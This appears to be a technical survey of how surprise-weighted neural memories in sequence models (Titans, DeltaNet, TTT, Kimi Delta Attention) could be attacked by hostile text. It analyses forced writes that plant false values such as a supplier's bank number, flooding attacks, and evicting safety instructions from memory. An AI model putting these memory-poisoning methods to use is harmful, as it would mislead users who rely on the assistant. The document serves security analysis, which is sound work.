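# Attacks on neural memories that write more when an input is surprising

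## Background: models that write to a memory while they read

A neural memory is a small set of weights that a model changes while it reads its input. The model is a sequence model, which reads text, audio or video as a series of tokens (for text, words or pieces of words) and produces an output at each token. Several recent designs change the memory more when it predicts the current input badly. This makes sensible use of limited storage, because input that the memory already predicts needs little storing. It also gives whoever writes the input some control over how much the memory changes, and in many applications a stranger writes part of the input.

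As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on Titans, the best-known design whose paper describes its writes in terms of surprise. Concern rests on three kinds of evidence that differ a lot in strength: the update equations, measured attacks on related recurrent models, and experiments that poison image classifiers while they adapt.

### Why use a fixed-size memory

Most language models are transformers, which keep a full record of the text they read. Irie and Gershman (2025) review the standard construction in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*. At each token, an attention layer multiplies the token's current vector by three learned matrices. This produces a key k, which labels the token's information; a value v, which is that information; and a query q, which the layer uses to look things up. The layer appends the new key and value to a list called the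 KV cache. It then takes the dot product of q with every key on the list, turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values.

The list grows by one entry per token, and the layer goes through the whole list for each token. Doubling the length of the text therefore roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

A fixed-size memory replaces the list with a matrix M. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), each head's matrix has 128 rows and 128 columns, or 16,384 numbers, however long the text is. A head is one of several copies of the mechanism that run side by side in a layer. An attention head with keys and values of the same width would store 256 numbers per token, so it would pass that size after 64 tokens and hold 256 million numbers after a million. Designers usually keep some attention layers, which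 makes the saving smaller but still large. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 75% less KV cache than full attention, and up to six times the generation speed at a context of a million tokens.

The drawback is that the memory mixes its contents together. Attention leaves each token separately addressable, as Jiang, Mao and colleagues (2026) put it in *V-CoLA*, while the matrix compresses the whole history into one object of fixed capacity.

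### Two ways to write a pair

The simplest write comes from linear attention, which drops the step that makes the weights add up to one. The output for a query q is then Σ vⱼ(kⱼᵀq): each past value, multiplied by the match between its key and the query. Because kⱼᵀq is a single number, this sum equals (Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ)q. The bracket does not depend on the query, so the model can keep it as one matrix and add to it as tokens arrive:

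M ← M + vkᵀ

Here vkᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢkⱼ, and reading the memory means computing Mq. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation and describes the memory's weakness. Pairs are never removed from M, so as they accumulate, a query for one value also returns parts of other values whose keys resemble the query.

The delta rule deals with this by checking what the memory returns for the key before writing. The model computes the prediction error e = v − Mk, the part of the value that the memory does not yet return, and writes only that:

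M ← M + θ(v − Mk)kᵀ = M + θekᵀ

The factor θ is the step size (β in papers on DeltaNet, the model that brought this rule into modern language modelling). The rule is one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½‖Mk − v‖². The entry of M in row i and column j multiplies the j-th component of k and feeds into the i-th component of Mk, so the derivative of the squared error with respect to that entry is (Mk − v)ᵢkⱼ. The matrix of these derivatives is (Mk − v)kᵀ, which is −ekᵀ. Subtracting θ times this gradient from M gives M + θekᵀ. Kim and Kothari (2026) write the rule in this form in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*.

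*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) notes that the same loss gives the additive write if the model always takes the gradient at the starting memory. If that memory is a matrix of zeros, the prediction is zero, the error is all of v, and the step is θvkᵀ. The additive write therefore computes every update as if the memory were still empty.

Suppose θ = 1 and an empty 2 × 2 memory receives the key k = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the value v = (5, 10). Both rules write the same matrix, with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Reading with the same key gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 and 6 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.8 = 10, which is exactly v.

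If the same pair arrives again, the additive rule adds the matrix a second time, and the memory returns (10, 20). Under the delta rule, the error is zero, so the memory does not change.

Suppose instead that the second input has the same key but a new value, (5, 0). The additive memory returns the sum of the two values, (10, 10). Under the delta rule, the error is (0, −10), so the memory writes a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (−6, −8) and then returns only the new value, (5, 0). With θ = 0.5, the correction is half as large and the memory returns (5, 5).

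The delta rule exists to handle that last case, because facts in a text can change. When a parcel moves from one depot to another, the memory should return the current depot. The same case is also the simplest form of an attack. A single input under the right key replaced what an earlier input had stored, and the write was large because the new value contradicted the old one.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

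Changing M by gradient steps is a small training run that happens while the model reads. Researchers call this run the inner loop and the weights it changes fast weights. The slow weights are the matrices that produce keys, values and queries, and the gates that set θ. Developers train these in the outer loop, which is ordinary training, and then leave them fixed.

The two loops are nested. During training, the model updates its memory as it reads a text and receives a score for its predictions. The outer loop then adjusts the slow weights to improve the predictions made with the updated memory. This requires gradients of gradients, because each inner update already contains a gradient. Tandon and colleagues show how much the nesting matters with a toy transformer that has no attention and so cannot remember anything before the current token. When they trained its starting weights without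 regard to the gradient steps it would take at test time, it did only slightly better with those steps than with no memory. Training the starting weights to reduce the loss after the updates made it perform almost as well as a transformer with full attention.

Kim and Kothari found a related effect in existing models. They took LaCT, a 760-million-parameter model with a fast-weight memory, and trained it further without changing its update rule. In this training, questions about a fact came only after thousands of tokens of other events. The model's score on BABILong, a test of reasoning over facts buried in long distracting text, rose to 31.1%, compared with 25.6% for the same model trained further on the event text alone. They do not establish whether the gain came from the delay or from practice at answering questions. Either way, two models with the same update equation can retain quite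 different information, so the equation alone does not determine how vulnerable a trained model is to attack.

An attacker's text enters through the inner loop, which uses it as training data. The outer loop trained the slow weights to make good use of ordinary text, but its objective doesn't reward withstanding hostile text unless developers include such text in the training data. This is an inference from how the training works, not a measurement.

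### Designs that share the write

Tandon and colleagues group most of these models under one objective, which they call key-value binding, where the model learns to predict each value from its key while reading. The models differ in what they use as memory and in what they add to the basic step.

| Design | Memory | Write |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Matrix | vkᵀ, whatever M already holds |
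| DeltaNet | Matrix | θekᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | Matrix | Fade all of M, then θekᵀ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Matrix | Fade each key dimension at its own rate, then θekᵀ |
| TTT-Linear, TTT-MLP | Matrix, or a small neural network | Gradient step on the key-value loss |
| Titans | Usually a small neural network | Gradient step with momentum and forgetting |
| LaCT (large-chunk test-time training) | Small neural network | One gradient update for a large block of tokens |

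When the memory in a test-time training (TTT) layer is a plain matrix, the update is the DeltaNet rule. When the memory is a small network, the gradient has no such short formula, but a badly predicted value still tends to produce a larger update.

The Gated DeltaNet papers use α for the fraction of the memory that survives each step, but here α is the fraction erased, as in Titans. Gated DeltaNet first shrinks M to (1 − α)M, then computes the error against the shrunken memory, and then writes θekᵀ.

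In these layers, "badly predicted" means that the memory inside one head of one layer does not accurately return the value paired with a key. The size of this error may not match how surprising a reader would find the sentence. The model that Tandon and colleagues built is an exception because its inner loop uses the loss on the next token, which measures how badly the model predicted the text itself.

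Some models with fast weights fall outside this family. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) turns the last matrix of a transformer's existing feed-forward blocks into a memory, and uses a loss that only rewards similarity between output and target. The loss's gradient does not depend on what the memory already returns, and the write is additive. An attacker could still fill such a memory, but inputs that contradict its contents would not cause larger writes.

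### Released models with delta-rule layers

Some large public models now use delta-rule layers. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues released Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that combines Kimi Delta Attention with full-attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series followed in February 2026. In each group of four layers, the first three use Gated DeltaNet (Marie, 2026, *Qwen3.5 Medium Models*) and the last uses full attention.

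The largest example so far is Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers out of 93. Moonshot kept all 69 in K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released on November 4, 2026. None of these models contains a Titans memory, so the matrix form with the delta rule matters most to anyone worried about systems already in use.

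These models have spread partly because they need less computation, but also because they perform well. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) compares three versions of a 25-billion-parameter model trained on the same schedule. The version with Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers averaged 53.8% over nine benchmarks, while the version with full attention in every layer averaged 49.9%. The Gated DeltaNet version scored higher on eight of the nine. Purely recurrent models look weaker on long texts. Tandon and colleagues found that Gated DeltaNet did worse relative to full attention as the context grew towards 128,000 tokens. The Qwen Team keep full attention in one of every four layers partly for this reason.

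The remaining attention layers also matter for security. If hostile text wipes a fact from the matrix memories, the attention layers' KV cache still holds the original tokens, and the model may recover the fact from there. How well it recovers has to be tested, and the results for a hybrid could differ a good deal from those for a purely recurrent model. In K3.1 Pro, recovery may also depend on a learned component that picks up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query, because the attention layers no longer look at all of them.

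### What the attacker controls

The attacker in this setting writes some of the text the model reads, such as a web page an assistant fetches, a document a user uploads for summary, or a message in an inbox. The attacker does not control the slow weights, the user's words or the operator's instructions, and usually cannot choose where in the sequence the hostile passage appears.

Several things limit such an attacker's control over the memory. The attacker chooses tokens, but the slow weights turn them into keys, values and gate settings, so a particular key may be hard or impossible to produce. The keys also depend on the text before the passage, because earlier layers mix it in before a memory layer computes its key. In the Qwen design, each head has its own memory with different keys, so one passage has to work against many memories at once. The design also scales every key to length 1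 and keeps θ between 0 and 1, which limits how much one token can write for a given error.

An attacker may know the model very well. The weights of Kimi Linear and Kimi K3 are public, so an attacker can run a copy, watch how its memory changes, and search for the text that changes it most. The attacker would still have to guess the rest of the victim's input.

Language models are already vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a hostile passage contains instructions and the model obeys them. An attack on the memory does not require the model to obey anything. In a transformer, a hostile passage can add its own entries to the KV cache and compete for attention, but it cannot change the keys and values that the cache holds for earlier tokens. In a delta-rule layer, every write changes the same matrix that holds everything else. This difference follows from the equations, but it is harder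 to determine whether it gives an attacker much beyond what prompt injection already gives.

### What the attacker gains

A forced write is a large update that an attacker causes with input chosen for that purpose. It lets the attacker influence what the memory returns. For example, a user might tell an assistant that a supplier's bank account ends in 4417. If a hostile email then produces nearly the same key with a different number as its value, later lookups may return the attacker's number.

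A flooding attack uses up the memory's limited capacity with many writes. It doesn't require a particular key or plant a chosen answer in the memory. It makes the model remember badly, which is useful to someone who wants a long document to get a poor review or an automated assistant to lose track of its task.

Eviction aims to remove earlier content from the memory, such as a safety instruction at the start of the session or a warning in an earlier document. Later writes can displace that content, and in gated models, text that raises the forgetting rate can remove it with hardly any writing. In practice, eviction overlaps with the other aims. In the worked example, one forced write evicted the old value in the same step, and flooding evicts content indiscriminately. Separate names are still useful because a forced write is tested by checking whether the model gives the attacker's answer,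 while eviction is tested by checking whether it fails to give the right one.

Any test of an attack on these memories needs a baseline, because they lose a lot of information even without an attacker. Kim and Kothari further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet on event text and tested it on BABILong, where it answered 19.2% of the questions correctly at a length of about 4,000 tokens and 4.8% at about 8,000. A drop in recall after adding hostile text is therefore weak evidence that the attack works, unless harmless text of the same length causes a smaller drop.

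### How long the damage lasts

Most published designs start each sequence with a fresh memory. Feng and colleagues reset the fast weights to their trained starting values at document boundaries, so that nothing carries over from one sequence to the next. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Context into LLM Weights*, reset the weights before each independent context and note that an operator can discard the changes once a conversation ends. With these resets, a poisoned memory harms only the conversation that contained the poison.

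A single sequence can be long, however. According to Kimi's launch announcement, K3 has a context window of a million tokens, enough for an agent to read many web pages in one session, and updates accumulate throughout. The model's own output also goes into the memory. In Tandon and colleagues' design, for instance, the memory is updated whenever generated tokens fill a block of about a thousand. A wrong answer caused by a poisoned memory can therefore be written back into that memory as new evidence.

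Removing the effect of one input in the middle of a sequence is difficult. A Gated DeltaNet layer summarises all the tokens so far in one matrix, which *TokenGate* (2026) notes cannot be pruned token by token. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), written by engineers who build software for running such models, describes the corresponding state in K3 as overwriting itself in place. An operator who learns that one page was hostile cannot simply subtract what it wrote, because the later errors, and so the later writes, depended on it. The dependable remedy is to restore a copy of the state from before the page and reread everything after it.

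If an operator keeps the memory between sessions so that an assistant can learn about its user over months, the reset no longer limits the harm. An operator might also save the memory state after the model reads a shared document and then load it for many users, in which case one hostile passage in the document would reach all of them. Where the fast weights are part of the network's ordinary layers, keeping the memory also puts the model's general knowledge at risk. Tandon and colleagues worried about this for benign text, so they added a second, frozen layer beside each one that changes, to preserve what the model learned in training.

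## How surprise sets the size of a write

The harm one hostile token can do depends partly on how far it can move the memory in a single step. The Titans update contains most of what the other designs use. With a plain matrix as the memory, and without momentum and forgetting, it reduces to the delta rule.

### The Titans update

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, update the memory once for every token. Writing xₜ for the vector of the token at position t, the whole procedure is:

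kₜ = W_K xₜ, vₜ = W_V xₜ, qₜ = W_Q xₜ

ℓ(M; xₜ) = ½‖M(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

yₜ = M(qₜ)

The key, value and query come from learned matrices, as in attention. The model also runs a short convolution over each of them, which mixes in neighbouring tokens, and it scales keys and queries to length 1.

The loss ℓ is the same squared error as before, but the memory's prediction is now written M(k) because M may be a network. The gradient ∇ℓ measures how the loss would change if each of the memory's weights changed slightly. Behrouz and colleagues call this gradient the momentary surprise. They describe it as a gradient "with respect to the input", but their derivation for a linear memory differentiates with respect to the memory's weights, and the update only makes sense that way. Their loss lacks the ½ used here, which doubles the gradient, so θ here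 is twice the θ in their paper.

Next, the model multiplies the gradient by the step size θ and adds a fraction η of the previous update to get the combined update S. The carried-over part, called the "past surprise", is needed because the gradient can become tiny after a few surprising tokens, and the memory would then miss useful details that follow them. Finally, the model erases a fraction α of the old memory and adds S. It computes θ, η and α from the current token. *Mela* (Chen, 2026), which describes a later model with the same kind of update, uses α for the fraction kept instead.

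The parcel example from the background section shows the order of operations. A linear memory returns (5, 10) for some key of length 1, and the value (5, 0) arrives under the same key with θ = 0.5. Suppose α = 0.1 and no earlier update carries over. The error is (0, −10), so the write adds (0, −5) to the answer, while the erasure shrinks the old answer to (4.5, 9). The memory now returns the sum, (4.5, 4). Gated DeltaNet would return (4.75, 4.5), because it erases before computing the error. If η is 0.8 at the next token, Titans applies 80% of the same write again, even if the memory predicts that token perfectly.

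Retrieval is an ordinary forward pass, which doesn't change the weights. A question can still harm the memory, because the model writes the keys and values from the question's tokens like any others.

### The size of one write

For a linear memory, the current token contributes the delta-rule write θekᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is θeᵢkⱼ. Squaring all the entries, adding them up and taking the square root gives

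size of write = θ‖e‖‖k‖

where ‖e‖ and ‖k‖ are the lengths of the error and the key. If keys have length 1, as in Titans and the Qwen models, the size is just θ‖e‖.

Suppose that keys and values both have length 1 and θ is the same for every token. A familiar input, which the memory predicts almost correctly, might have an error of length 0.1. The input that most strongly contradicts a stored value u pairs the same key with −u. The memory returns u, so the error is −2u, which has length 2. This write is 20 times as large as the one for the familiar input.

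If the memory returns zero for the key of a completely new fact, the error is the whole value and has length 1. Contradicting a stored fact gets an attacker at most twice the write that adding a new one does, as long as values have length 1 and the memory returns nothing longer. Values may not have length 1 in Titans, because the paper describes scaling keys and queries but not values. An attacker who found text with unusually long values could then get a larger error without contradicting anything.

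The size of a write also differs from its effect on later answers. A write under k changes what the memory returns for a query q by θe(kᵀq). When the query equals the key, the change is θ‖k‖²e, so one write removes the fraction θ‖k‖² of the error. Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, measured θ‖k‖² in two trained TTT-Linear models, with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The median for each layer was between about 0.0013 and 0.042. Under the plain delta rule, a typical token would correct about 0.1% to 4% of the error at its own key. TTT-Linear uses a modified loss, so these numbers only give a sense of scale. They are also medians on ordinary prose (*War and Peace*), whereas an attacker would look for atypical inputs.

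### Titans has no threshold

A common description of Titans suggests that it filters its input. According to *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), Google's blog post about the design, the memory updates "only with the most novel and context-breaking information". In the post's examples, if the memory already expects an animal word, the word "cat" produces low surprise and the model "can safely skip memorizing" it. A picture of a banana peel in the middle of a financial report produces high surprise, and the model stores it.

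The equations contain no such filter, so every token contributes its gradient times its step size. The word "cat" causes a small write, and the banana peel causes a larger one if their step sizes are similar. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TTT layers, describes the same behaviour more carefully, saying that the memory "remembers inputs that produce large gradients". The memory changes even when a token produces no error, because forgetting and momentum still act. Some other memory systems do keep or drop whole items by comparing a surprise score with a threshold, and they have different weaknesses.

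If the memory wrote only when the error exceeded 0.5, the familiar input in the example would write nothing, and an attacker would need an error above 0.5 to have any effect. Without a threshold, unsurprising text also changes the memory, and small writes can add up. For example, 100 tokens with mutually perpendicular keys and an error of 0.1 each produce a combined write of size θ × √(100 × 0.1²) = θ, the same size as the write for one completely new fact. A monitor that checks only for unusually large gradients would flag none of these tokens. However, this calculation doesn't show whether an attacker could find ordinary-looking text with such keys.

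### The step size also depends on the token

The ratio of 1 to 20 assumed equal step sizes, but trained models do not use equal step sizes. In TTT layers, Sun and colleagues compute

θ = θ_base × σ(w · x)

where w is a learned vector and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They set θ_base to 1 for TTT-Linear and 0.1 for TTT-MLP. If the familiar input gets θ = 0.9 and the contradicting input gets θ = 0.03, their writes have sizes 0.09 and 0.06, and the familiar input writes more.

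Sun and colleagues also interpret this factor as a gate on the gradient. It is a soft gate, since a sigmoid never reaches exactly zero. Its value depends on the token's vector x, not on the memory's prediction or the size of the error, though it may still reflect context that earlier layers have mixed into x.

*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) provides good evidence that this factor matters in a trained model. It introduces E²-TTT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that combines a neural-network memory with attention over the last 512 tokens. Like Titans, E²-TTT computes its step size, momentum and forgetting from each token. In one test, the researchers shuffled the trained model's step sizes among the tokens of each sequence, so the model used the same step sizes but with the wrong tokens. Its accuracy at finding a passkey hidden in about 16,000 tokens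 of text fell from 93.6% to 6.0%. Shuffling the momentum factors instead lowered it only to 86.2%, and shuffling the values that control forgetting lowered it to 91.8%.

Shuffling the step sizes barely affected general language modelling. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 19.94 to 20.39. The shuffling mainly harmed long-range recall, which is also what someone attacking the memory would want to harm.

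An attacker can therefore enlarge a write with text that the memory predicts badly or with text for which the slow weights produce a large step size. The second could be easier, because the step size depends on learned weights and the token's vector. At least in the first layer, an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate it without knowing what the victim's memory holds. The error depends directly on the victim's memory. The shuffling test does not show whether the error or the step size matters more, because the researchers did not shuffle the errors. They also did not test hostile text.

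### Memories with more than one layer

The formula θ‖e‖‖k‖ holds when the memory is a matrix, but Titans usually uses a small network instead. Behrouz and colleagues report in the blog post that deeper memories consistently had lower perplexity than shallower ones of the same size, which gives developers a reason to prefer them.

Consider a memory with two layers, M(k) = W₂h, where h = φ(W₁k) is the vector of hidden features and φ is a nonlinear function applied to each component. The gradient step changes both matrices:

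write to W₂ = θehᵀ

write to W₁ = θ[(W₂ᵀe) ⊙ φ′(W₁k)]kᵀ

Here ⊙ means multiplying component by component, and φ′ is the slope of φ. The last layer has the same form as before, with the hidden features in place of the key. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* that this holds for any memory whose last layer is linear and has no constant offset, however many layers come before it.

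If the error is zero, both writes are zero, so a perfectly predicted value still causes no surprise. For any other error, the size of the write now also depends on the memory's current weights. Two keys of length 1 with equal errors can have hidden features of length 0.5 and 3, and the second causes a last-layer write six times as large. Scaling keys to length 1 no longer bounds the write, because it doesn't bound the length of h. A large error can also hardly change W₂, if the key's hidden features are close to zero.

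The write to W₁ contains W₂ᵀ, so doubling every entry of W₂ doubles that write for the same error. An attacker might therefore use early writes to enlarge W₂ and make later writes larger. This is a conjecture from the equations. Forgetting works against this attack, and so does the effect of a larger W₂ on the predictions and hence the errors.

### Other losses respond to different inputs

*It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a range of sequence models and finds that almost all use either a squared error or a dot product as the inner loss. What an attacker can exploit depends on which loss a model uses and what it does to the prediction before computing that loss.

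TTT-Linear is a squared-error model with a complication. Its inner model is f(k) = k + LN(Mk). LN stands for layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's components, divides by their standard deviation s, and then applies a learned gain and offset to each component. Because f adds the key back in, the normalised prediction has to match v − k rather than v. Hu worked out the gradient for this loss. With the gains at 1 and the offsets at 0, as at the start of training, the prediction's own contribution cancels almost exactly. The write then has size

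(θ/s)‖p‖‖k‖

where p is the part of the target v − k that remains after removing its mean and its component along the normalised prediction.

This behaves quite differently from the delta rule. A target that points the same way as the prediction causes no write, even if it is ten times as long. A target that points exactly the opposite way also causes no write, although it was the strongest contradiction in the delta-rule example. For a target of a given length, the write is largest when the target is perpendicular to the prediction. Training makes the gains unequal, so the cancellation is no longer exact in a trained model. Even so, an attacker could be wrong to assume that the most contradictory value always forces the largest write in TTT-Linear.

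An attacker could also exploit the division by s by looking for keys k for which the components of Mk are nearly equal. For such keys, s is small and the write is large. The reference code adds 10⁻⁶ to the variance before taking the square root, so 1/s can reach 1,000 in principle. Finding out how small s becomes on real text would require measurement.

For a linear memory, the dot-product loss −vᵀMk gives the additive write of linear attention, which has size θ‖v‖‖k‖. This size does not depend on prediction error, so knowing the memory's contents does not help an attacker who only wants a large write.

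Hu points out that a dot-product write is independent of the memory's contents only when the memory is linear, or when the write is to a linear last layer whose features stay fixed. *Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses a dot-product loss in LaCT, whose memory is a network with three matrices. The write to the last matrix, θvhᵀ, contains no prediction error, but it still depends on the memory's contents because the hidden features h depend on the other two matrices, which earlier text has already changed.

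The table leaves out momentum and forgetting. Each row also gives the attacker the step size θ as a target.

| Memory and loss | Size of the write | What else an attacker could try to influence |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix, squared error (DeltaNet) | θ‖e‖‖k‖ | Distance between the value and the memory's answer |
| Matrix, squared error after normalisation (TTT-Linear, before training changes the gains) | (θ/s)‖p‖‖k‖ | Angle between target and prediction, flatness of the prediction |
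| Matrix, dot product | θ‖v‖‖k‖ | Length of the value and of the key |
| Network, squared error (Titans) | θ‖e‖‖h‖ in the last layer | Error, hidden features of the key |
| Network, dot product (LaCT) | θ‖v‖‖h‖ in the last layer | Length of the value, hidden features of the key |

Some designs weaken the link between surprise and writing. One version of LaCT rescales the combined update from a whole block of tokens to a roughly fixed size, so θ determines only each token's share. YAAD, a model Behrouz and colleagues propose in their comparison, has a cut-off on the error. An error above the cut-off still causes a write, but the loss no longer makes that write grow in proportion to the error.

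### Where attention sits relative to the memory

The formulas start from the vector x that reaches the memory, but an attacker chooses only the text. Titans has three arrangements, which differ in how they turn the text into x.

In memory as a context (MAC), the model cuts the input into segments. It uses the current segment to query the memory, then applies attention to a sequence made of fixed learned vectors, the retrieved material and the segment. The model updates the memory with the output of attention rather than the original tokens. Behrouz and colleagues argue that attention helps the memory store only the useful information from a segment.

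That may help against an attacker, because each key and value now depends on the victim's other text and on what the memory returned, which makes it harder to aim a write at a particular key. But a hostile sentence can also alter the vectors that attention produces for harmless tokens in the same segment, and the memory then writes those altered vectors. Material retrieved from an already poisoned memory can be written back to it in the same way. Both effects follow from the architecture, but their size is unknown.

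Memory as a gate (MAG) runs the memory and attention in parallel. The memory receives the input directly, attention covers a sliding window of recent tokens, and a learned gate combines their outputs. A hostile token in the first block therefore reaches the memory without passing through attention. The gate may then reduce the memory's influence on the output, so an attacker could change the memory a great deal with little effect on the answer.

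Memory as a layer (MAL) puts the memory before attention, so here too the first memory receives the text before any attention does. Attention then works on the memory's output. A residual connection carries the original input around each block, so bad output from the memory does not completely replace that input. Behrouz and colleagues also test the memory without any attention, which removes the window of recent tokens that might compensate for a damaged memory.

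These differences are clearest in the first block of a model, because in a stack of MAG or MAL blocks every later memory receives vectors that attention has already processed. The paper does not fully specify this structure. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the model without official code and could not tell whether the MAC block was meant to be a single shallow encoder or a stackable layer. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* also used its own reproduction because there was still no official code in 2026. An attack developed on one of these versions might need considerable changes to work on another.

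## Whether prediction error decides what trained memories store

An attack that exploits surprise works only if surprise affects what the trained model stores. The formula for the size of a write includes the prediction error, but the outer loop might have produced slow weights that make the error matter little. Several researchers have tested this by removing the error from the update and measuring how much worse the model performs. Perplexity gets about 3% worse, and performance drops much more when the model has to find one item among distracting ones.

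### Removing the prediction from trained layers

For a plain matrix, the delta-rule write splits into two parts:

θekᵀ = θvkᵀ − θ(Mk)kᵀ

Deleting the second part leaves the additive write of linear attention, which surprise does not affect.

Hu made a similar deletion in released TTT models. Their loss normalises the memory's output, which complicates the gradient, but it still separates into a part from the prediction and a part from the target. On average, the prediction part was 0.27 times as long as the whole gradient in the 760-million-parameter TTT-Linear model, 0.25 times in the 1.3-billion-parameter TTT-Linear model, and 0.32 times in a 760-million-parameter TTT-MLP model. The two parts can partly cancel, so these ratios are not shares of a total.

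Hu then ran both TTT-Linear models on *War and Peace*, in 49 windows of 2,048 tokens with a fresh memory for each window. This gave 100,303 scored predictions for each of five versions of the update.

| Update | Perplexity, 760M | Perplexity, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Prediction part removed | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Prediction part removed, gradient length restored | 13.13 | 11.66 |
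| Gradient reversed | 2,596 | 1,530 |
| No writes at all | 54.18 | 50.56 |

Freezing the memory multiplied perplexity by 4.2 in the smaller model and 4.5 in the larger, so both models depend heavily on their writes. They depend much less on the prediction part, since removing it raised perplexity by about 3%.

After deleting the prediction part of each token's gradient, Hu scaled the rest back up to the gradient's original length. This took an average increase of less than 2%, so the prediction part had little effect on the size of the writes on this text. The effect could still be large for rare tokens without showing in the average, and an attacker who wants large writes would search for those tokens.

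Hu's deletion also leaves some surprise in place, because the normalisation still makes the target part depend on what the memory holds. The 3% therefore measures only the effect of removing the explicit subtraction. Removing all dependence on the memory's contents might hurt performance more, but nobody seems to have measured this.

The choice of text also matters because *War and Peace* is one novel, the models may have seen it in training, and Hu did not add the contradictory facts that the subtraction is meant to handle. The penalty was small or negative near the start of each window and generally larger later, which would fit damage that builds up over successive updates. A 2,048-token window is short for a model meant to read long documents.

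### Recall suffers more than perplexity

*Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) provides the best evidence that prediction error does matter. Its model extends Gated DeltaNet with separate gates for removing old content and writing new content. The control has the same gates and training recipe, but it uses an additive write, which adds new content regardless of what the memory returns. Both models have 1.3 billion parameters and no attention layers. In the retrieval tests, a model has to recall a fact that appeared earlier, hidden in distracting text.

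| Test | With error correction | Additive write |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 15.90 | 16.28 |
| Retrieval with heavy interference, 4,000 tokens | 93.0% | 85.4% |
| Retrieval of a hard-to-guess value, 2,000 tokens | 89.8% | 72.1% |
| Retrieval among several competing keys, 4,000 tokens | 37.8% | 30.9% |
| Average of six real-world recall tasks | 29.9% | 29.1% |

When Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained without the error term, perplexity worsened by 2.4%, close to the figure Hu got by removing the term after training. Retrieval in the synthetic tests fell by 7 to 18 points, so a small change in perplexity is poor evidence that a memory doesn't need its error term. Scores on the real-world tasks fell by less than a point, so the size of the effect depends a lot on how much the stored items compete.

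These results support a narrower premise than "surprising inputs get stored". Error correction helps because it removes the old content stored under a key before writing the new value, and this also helps an attacker who contradicts a stored fact.

However, the delta rule fully replaces an old value only when the new one is written under a closely matching key. Hu simulated a 128-dimensional memory with a step size of 1, writing an old value and then a new one, each under its own noisy copy of the same key. Hu then read the memory with the original key and subtracted the answer's similarity to the old value from its similarity to the new one, so a score of 1 means complete replacement. Without noise, the delta rule scored 0.999. With noise, it scored 0.74, 0.38 and 0.13 when the typical cosine similarity between each copy and the original key was about 0.87, 0.66 and 0.40, respectively. The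 additive rule stayed within 0.001 of zero throughout. An attacker whose text produces only a roughly similar key would therefore get much less replacement, however false the new value is.

Assuming a step size of 1 also favours the attacker. In trained TTT-Linear models, Hu measured medians of θ‖k‖² from about 0.001 to 0.04. At those values, halving the error at a key under the plain delta rule would take more than 500 identical writes at the bottom of the range and about 16 at the top. Hu cautions that these medians do not give the fraction of error removed under the models' normalised loss, so the counts are only a rough guide, but they make it doubtful that one contradictory token with a typical step size would replace much. Repeating the claim, or finding words that receive a large step size, looks more promising.

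No comparable test of Titans appears to exist. Behrouz and colleagues credit part of its performance to the surprise mechanism, but they base this on comparisons with models that differ in several ways. Their ablations changed one component at a time, either making the memory linear or removing the convolution, momentum, forgetting or the fixed learned vectors. Each change raised perplexity, from 27.01 to between 27.63 and 29.04, but none removed the prediction error from the loss. Di Nepi and colleagues found that the memory consistently improved on attention alone in their reimplementation, which shows that the memory is useful but not which part of its update makes it useful.

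### The argument that these layers are linear attention

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that test-time training layers do not work by storing and retrieving at all. They prove that, if the memory's last layer is linear and has no constant offset, the output for a query after any number of plain gradient steps is

y = (M₀ + Σ v̂ᵢk̂ᵢᵀ)q̂

Here M₀ is the last layer's starting matrix, k̂ᵢ is the hidden features of the i-th key, and q̂ is those of the query. The effective value v̂ᵢ is −θ times the derivative of the loss with respect to the memory's output. The expression has the same form as linear attention, but with learned, changing features in place of the raw keys and queries.

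Surprise remains in the theorem's update when the loss is the squared error. In that case v̂ᵢ equals θeᵢ, where eᵢ is the prediction error, so each effective value still depends on what the memory held when the token arrived. The effective value reduces to θvᵢ only for a dot-product loss.

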